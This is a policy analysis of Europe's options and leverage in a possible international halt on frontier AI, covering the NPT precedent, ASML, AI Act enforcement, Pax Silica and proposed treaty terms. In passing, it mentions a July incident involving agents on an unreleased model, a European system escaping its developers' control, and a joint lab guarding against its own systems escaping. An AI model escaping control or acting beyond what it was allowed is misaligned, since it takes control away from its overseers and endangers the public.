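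For Europe, the most important difference between the NPT and an AI halt is what each forbids. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, so the NPT could ban a bomb and still let a power station run on material from the same centrifuges. A capable general-purpose AI model is both the civil product and the possible danger. West Germany renounced nuclear weapons, which its companies did not sell, but a halt with a low limit would require Mistral to stop training its main product. An AI treaty with its own version of Article IV could protect narrow scientific and industrial models, but it could hardly protect the right to build frontier models without abolishing the halt. Hatz describes a proposal called "NPT+" that would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI and share the benefits with the rest. Shared benefits might satisfy a hospital, but probably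 not a government that wants three AI labs of its own.

Private companies own frontier AI, whereas governments owned the bombs and Euratom owned the civil nuclear material. Private ownership is less of an obstacle to enforcement than it seems, since the US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market with one order. But it makes agreement harder, because companies with a lot to lose can lobby against a limit before any government signs it.

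AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The NPT recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and nearly every other country still has none. Europe is months behind in AI, and a treaty that fixed the ranking on a given day would make permanent a lead that might otherwise change hands before the first five-year review. Europeans would therefore have better reason to object than Strauß had. They also could not bargain for eight years, as the West Germans and Italians did, because the models under negotiation would be long out of date.

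In 1967 Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, which the treaty would allow them to keep, and much of the German anger was about being ranked below them. No European country has a frontier AI lab, so a freeze would put all EU members in the same position. They would avoid a similar quarrel among themselves, but none of them could stay out of the agreement as comfortably as France stayed out of the treaty.

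Belief in the danger may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even fear of nuclear war did not make every limit acceptable. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States thinks it is winning the AI race and has not reached that point with China.

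The NPT therefore supports only the claim that European governments accepted a lasting inequality when they could keep their civil nuclear industry and enough of their leaders believed the treaty would make Europe safer, even though many disliked the treaty and some gave in to pressure. It is not an example of Europeans giving up a civil technology so that others could stay ahead in it.

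## Europe's bargaining power and the terms it could ask for

West Germany and Italy won concessions on the NPT because Washington and Moscow wanted their signatures. Europe could expect good terms in an AI halt only if it again had something that the leading powers needed. The obvious candidate is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Europe also has a large market and the Commission's powers over AI models, and it could cause trouble by staying outside the halt.

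### ASML as a threat and as an offer

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, in a process called lithography. The smallest feature they can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ ÷ NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good production. The older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12. Chipmakers can get finer patterns from the older machines by exposing the silicon several times, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips. Only ASML makes EUV machines.

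An embargo on ASML's EUV machines would still be a poor threat. ASML earns only 1 percent of its revenue in Europe and sells these machines almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The company would lose nearly all its EUV business, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer for decisions made in Washington. American developers would keep the chips they already have, and installed machines would go on making more. Withholding maintenance would have an effect sooner, but it would harm the same companies.

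Washington could also retaliate. ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and American export rules can cover foreign products that rely on American technology. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Congress is now working on the MATCH Act, which would further restrict sales and servicing of immersion machines for Chinese customers. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it.

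The Dutch government issues the licences for ASML's exports, so the EU does not control them as a bloc. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its own bargaining position by having no cohesive semiconductor policy.

Europe would gain more bargaining power by offering ASML's help with a halt than by threatening an embargo. If a halt limits chip production, as MIRI's draft does, inspectors would need to know where ASML's machines are and whether they are running. ASML installed the machines and its engineers service them, so Europe could share that knowledge with inspectors. It could also promise to stop deliveries to any country that breaks the agreement. The United States would have a reason to want this offer, but it could punish an embargo in many ways.

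### What the Commission can do to a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A serious case could go through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
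3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fine is a weaker sanction than exclusion from the EU market. A hypothetical company with revenue of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €1.5 billion but would lose €10 billion in annual revenue if it could no longer sell there.

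Neither sanction would stop anyone from training a model in California. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the July incident ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The Commission could keep such a model away from European customers, but that would not have protected Hugging Face in that incident.

European governments have been slow to apply the law. By early November, 16 of the 27 had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming a national authority, according to mitk.am. Ten had made only a preliminary choice, and six had made none. Sergey Lagodinsky, the German MEP who signed the call for red lines, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against them. The delay does not directly affect the largest models, which the Commission supervises itself, but it makes European threats of strict enforcement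 less convincing.

Enforcement can also bring American retaliation. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 in an advertising case, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. He might see a recall of an American model as a worse provocation. But if the United States had joined a halt, the Commission's powers would be useful to both sides, because the EU already has a legal way to take a banned model off its market.

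### The market, and the threat to stay outside

The EU has about 450 million people, many of whom work for companies that have barely started using AI. Their business would become more valuable to American developers during a halt, because developers with no better model to sell would have to find more customers for their existing ones.

Europe would nevertheless find it hard to close that market. European customers would resist a ban on American models, which would do to them what Washington did in June, but by their own governments' choice. At the Slush technology conference in November, more than 35 founders and business leaders called for investment in access to frontier AI as well as in European computing power, according to Tech.eu's *€100B in company value, one shared ambition* (2026).

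France and the Netherlands favour a milder measure. IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026) reports that they want a targeted preference for European suppliers of strategic technologies, depending on how much value the suppliers create in the EU. This would take some sales from American companies without cutting hospitals off from the AI models they use. The preference would be more useful in a negotiation if Europe could give it up in exchange for concessions, but its advocates want it for its own sake.

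Europe's refusal to join would also be a problem for the United States and China. Suppose both had halted frontier AI development, and the best American model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40 percent of full speed, the JUPITER supercomputer could repeat that training run in about 600 days if it did nothing else. The two countries therefore couldn't ignore Europe for long, but they would have time to respond, and they could refuse to sell Europe new chips.

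Europe's signature would therefore have some value for a halt that the United States and China already support, but offering it is unlikely to persuade the US government to start one.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Europe has some recent experience of joining a US-led technology agreement. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It wants participants to coordinate their export controls and depend less on suppliers that could pressure them, above all China. According to VOA, the State Department insisted that it did not intend to isolate any country.

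European governments joined Pax Silica separately. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that Greece, Finland and Sweden signed before the EU did, and that France called the pact colonisation. The Commission signed for the EU in late June 2026. Germany and the Netherlands joined at about the same time, according to RANE's *EU, U.S., China* (2026), and Italy followed on 31 July. The Dutch government hoped membership would help the country keep its leading role in chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026).

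The EU's accession attracted little scrutiny. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the member states' ambassadors authorised it without a debate in the European Parliament and that nobody published an impact assessment.

In November Washington wanted more. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes a plan to turn the supply chain alliance into a wider economic security pact. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*, European governments had three main objections to the draft:

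- "Sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were so vague that Washington could introduce restrictions and expect its allies to copy them.
- Trump's term "super intelligence" did not fit the AI Act, which already defines artificial intelligence.
- A working group on regulation that favours innovation could become a way of putting pressure on EU law.

They also remembered the AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 US rule that would have limited advanced chip exports to some EU countries but not others. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

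On 11 November the member states gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate. The EU was absent on 15 November, when the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration at a ceremony with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

The signed text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, met one of the three objections. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence, which is close to what the Commission had asked for. The definition of sensitive technologies remained broad, covering goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or "undue economic leverage". ASML's machines would presumably qualify, and so might the parameters of a frontier model. The proposed working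 group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" also remained.

The State Department's Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anews. Three weeks after the ceremony, there appears to be no public report that any of them has signed or refused.

They have probably lost little by waiting. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out that the declaration is not binding, provides no money and guarantees Europe no share of chip production, data centres or AI models. The article describes a real but limited benefit in sharing information about supply risks, and warns that Europe could coordinate restrictions without gaining anything comparable in return.

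The episode is still a warning about how a halt could be negotiated. Washington wrote the text, set the date and went ahead without the EU, and individual member states had already shown they would join American initiatives on their own. A binding treaty that overlapped with the AI Act would generally need the European Parliament's consent, so the EU could not join one as quietly as it joined Pax Silica. The consent requirement would give EU negotiators more time and a good excuse to insist on changes, but they would need to agree on those changes before Washington chose a date.

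### What Europe could ask for

Few of the possible terms are new. Even an expiry date has a precedent in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

| Term | Problem it addresses | Published proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling instead of a freeze | Permanent ranking of developers | Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ operations | Europe lacks the chips to reach it |
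| Guaranteed access to existing models | Another cut like that of June 2026 | "NPT+", as described by Hatz | The owner can still switch off a model it hosts |
| Protected room for narrow AI and small models | Harm to industry and science | MIRI's draft | The United States or China could veto exceptions |
| A vote on thresholds | Limits chosen without Europe | MIRI's council, which may admit new members | Washington and Beijing would keep their vetoes |
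| A shared research laboratory | Loss of expertise and of any role at the frontier | *A Narrow Path* | The host country could control it |
| An expiry date | Permanent inferiority | Future of Life Institute's letter of 2023 | Developers would prepare to race again |

A ceiling near 10²⁶ operations would suit Europe better than Aguirre's. JUPITER could complete a training run of that size in about four months, so a European lab could reach the limit with an existing machine. American models above the ceiling would have to leave the market, since otherwise their owners would keep the advantage it was meant to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic would fight such a rollback much harder than a high ceiling that let them keep their products on the market.

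Europe should want at least a treaty promise of access. Washington broke no treaty in June, but it could invoke national security against one. A stronger guarantee would put sealed copies of the best models on European servers, with permission to open them if the supplier cut off service. Storing them would be easy, since a model of Large 4's size fits on a few hard drives, but security is a serious obstacle because each additional copy gives thieves another target. Washington could also use the broad language of the San Francisco Declaration to argue for keeping the copies in the United States.

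The rules for small models are easier to design. Europe could ask for automatic approval of training runs unless inspectors object within, say, 30 days. It could also ask to raise MIRI's threshold for approval from 10²² to 10²³ operations, so that Mistral would not need permission for every experiment that takes a few hours. Narrow AI is harder to protect, because somebody has to decide when a model for designing medicines has become too general. An independent technical panel could decide this more fairly than two governments with vetoes, although it could also be wrong.

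The value of a vote depends on what happens when members cannot agree. If the limit stays the same unless all members consent to a change, a European veto would protect Mistral from a stricter limit but could not get it a higher one. If the limit fell automatically each year to offset better methods, the same veto would let Europe block an increase and do little else. European negotiators should therefore examine the default rule as closely as their voting rights. They would also have to settle how the EU casts its vote, since a veto that any of 27 governments could trigger would alarm the other members.

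*A Narrow Path* proposes a joint international laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. European researchers could work there on problems that no national lab was allowed to pursue, and European governments would know what the most advanced systems could do. The laboratory would need extraordinary protection against theft and against its own systems escaping. It would also need one or more sites, and a host government would have an advantage that no voting rule could remove, so Europe could ask for its own site with a full copy of the work.

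Under a high ceiling, an expiry date would help only if it came well after the large gigafactories reached full size. A halt until 2032 would probably leave time to build the sites and train on them. As the date approached, every developer would have an incentive to stockpile chips and ideas. Members could reduce that incentive by ending the halt in stages, raising the limit a little each year, but a government that feared loss of control would want evidence of safety before each step.

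If Europe could get only two of these terms, a common ceiling and guaranteed access would do most for its sovereignty. The ceiling would let European labs advance, and guaranteed access would protect customers until those labs have done so.

### A coalition of middle powers

Europe does not have to wait for the United States to act first. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) propose that countries unable to win the race to superintelligence form a coalition to stop it. Members would accept limits themselves and put economic pressure on countries that continue. Each new member would add to the pressure, until even a superpower would rather join than continue. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, has promoted this approach.

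The plan has an attractive starting point because middle powers control much of the chip supply chain. They include the Netherlands, home of ASML; Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors in EUV machines; South Korea, which makes memory chips; and Japan, which supplies chemicals and equipment. Together they could do far more than the Netherlands alone.

But Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have just signed a declaration with Washington to protect that same supply chain. The declaration is not legally binding, but it shows which partner they have chosen. Several also rely on American troops for their defence. They would have to care enough about AI risk to endanger that relationship, and so far none has shown signs of doing so.

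Some European governments want to act. At a meeting of EU digital ministers on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, urged the EU to take a common position and promote an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which cites Politico. Hungary wants independent evaluators inside frontier labs. It has also proposed an EU Frontier AI Safety Team with the power to slow or stop risky models, according to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Hungary is also one of the six countries that have not chosen an authority to enforce the AI Act. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that Europe should help create the framework even if others considered AI safety their own business.

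The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, stressed that Europe had to catch up in advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. A European coalition would need Germany, and Germany wants three frontier labs. Germany might first support an agreement on incidents and evaluation, which wouldn't require any of its labs to stop. Such an agreement would achieve much less than Conjecture's plan, but European ministers have come close to requesting one.

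### Staying out while others stop

The opposite strategy is to let others halt and overtake them while they do. In theory, this is even better for a European lab than a common ceiling, because a country outside the agreement has no ceiling. Even a freeze would help an outsider, which could keep advancing while everyone else stopped.

In practice, Europe would need American chips to break an American-led halt. Washington could refuse to deliver them and also suspend access to existing models, just when Europe had the fewest substitutes for either. Breaking the halt would also defeat its purpose, because a European system that escaped its developers' control would be as dangerous as an American one. A government that did not believe in the danger might go ahead anyway, but it would have to expect other governments to treat its data centres as a threat.

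A short delay is more defensible. Europe could refuse to sign until it had acceptable terms, but promise not to train beyond the proposed ceiling in the meantime. If the ceiling were high, Mistral would give up nothing, and the other powers would have less reason to retaliate.

### Who would want which outcome

To illustrate how European interests differ, the table gives a simple ranking of the outcomes for each party, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). It assumes that the common ceiling is well above Mistral's present level, that existing models stay on sale, and that Europe risks losing American chips and models if it stays out of an American halt. A European halt without the United States would limit what Europeans develop, but they could still buy American models.

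| Outcome | European frontier lab | Industrial user | Government that fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States halts, Europe joins | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| United States halts, Europe stays out | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| United States continues, Europe halts | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither halts | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Mistral wants its strongest rivals to stop and would prefer no limit on itself. It might risk losing American chips for a chance to lead the world, but it would rather join the halt if it considered retaliation certain. It has never publicly asked for anything like this. Mensch rejected even a slowdown, though the proposals he was responding to did not state a ceiling.

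Companies that use AI want better models and care less about where they come from. They therefore prefer outcomes in which American developers continue their frontier work, and have most to fear from a dispute that cuts off their supplier. Some companies take a longer view. CursDeGuvernare reports that Airbus, Siemens and BMW joined Mistral in the Paris pledge to reduce Europe's lag. Airbus is also working with Mistral on aircraft design. A company that invests in a European supplier may well prefer a joint halt to one that stops only that supplier.

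A government worried about frontier AI cares most about stopping the developers closest to building dangerous systems, and those developers are American. A halt in Europe alone would do little for safety, though it might set an example.

If the lab, the user and the government each had one vote, a joint halt would beat each of the other outcomes head-to-head by two votes to one. The lab and the government would prefer it to no halt, and the user and the government would prefer it to staying outside.

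A freeze changes the result, because the lab would then rather have no halt than join one. A majority would still prefer joining to staying out, and would prefer staying out to no halt, but would now prefer no halt to joining. Political scientists call this circle a Condorcet paradox. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. EU governments do not vote this way, and the three parties are not equally powerful, but the example suggests that a common ceiling could unite European interests that a freeze would divide.

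Europe can choose only its own course. If the United States halts, two of the three want Europe to join under either design. If the United States continues, the lab and the user both want Europe to continue too. Europe's natural position is therefore to promise that it will accept a ceiling once the United States does. This promise would remove one excuse for the United States to refuse, though it would not force it to act.

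### If China stays out

Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company would take about six months to catch up with the American leaders. If it did catch up, it could then pass the ceiling, while Mistral would have to stay below it.

The worried government would still prefer a joint halt to none, but the only benefit would be the extra time before a Chinese developer reached the same danger. The industrial user might like the halt more, since it could buy Chinese models that kept improving, though it would then depend on China instead of the United States. The limit would not constrain the lab at first. Once the lab reached it, it would be competing against companies that had no limit, and would probably want to leave the agreement.

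Europe could ask for a release clause that raises or suspends the ceiling if a developer outside the agreement exceeds it. Inspectors could test a Chinese model that was on sale, but they would know little about one that its developer kept secret. The clause could allow a false alarm, or a company that opposed the halt, to end it.

China might also see a halt as another exclusive American club. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing closed groupings in AI, according to VOA. That makes Pax Silica a poor foundation for a halt, although several of its members would be useful in enforcing one. Washington and Beijing are holding the more important talks without Europe. By mid-November, the two governments' emergency mechanism for reporting AI incidents was not yet operational.

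Europe's bargaining position would be stronger if China refused to join the halt. The United States would then need to slow Chinese developers by other means, most obviously by denying them chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act is meant to impose this on ASML, the Dutch equipment maker. In a halt, the Dutch government could agree to stop ASML from servicing immersion lithography machines in China in return for guaranteed access to American models and a European vote on the ceiling. ASML would lose Chinese business and would want compensation. China might also retaliate against other European companies, so the Netherlands would need the support of the rest of the EU before making the offer.
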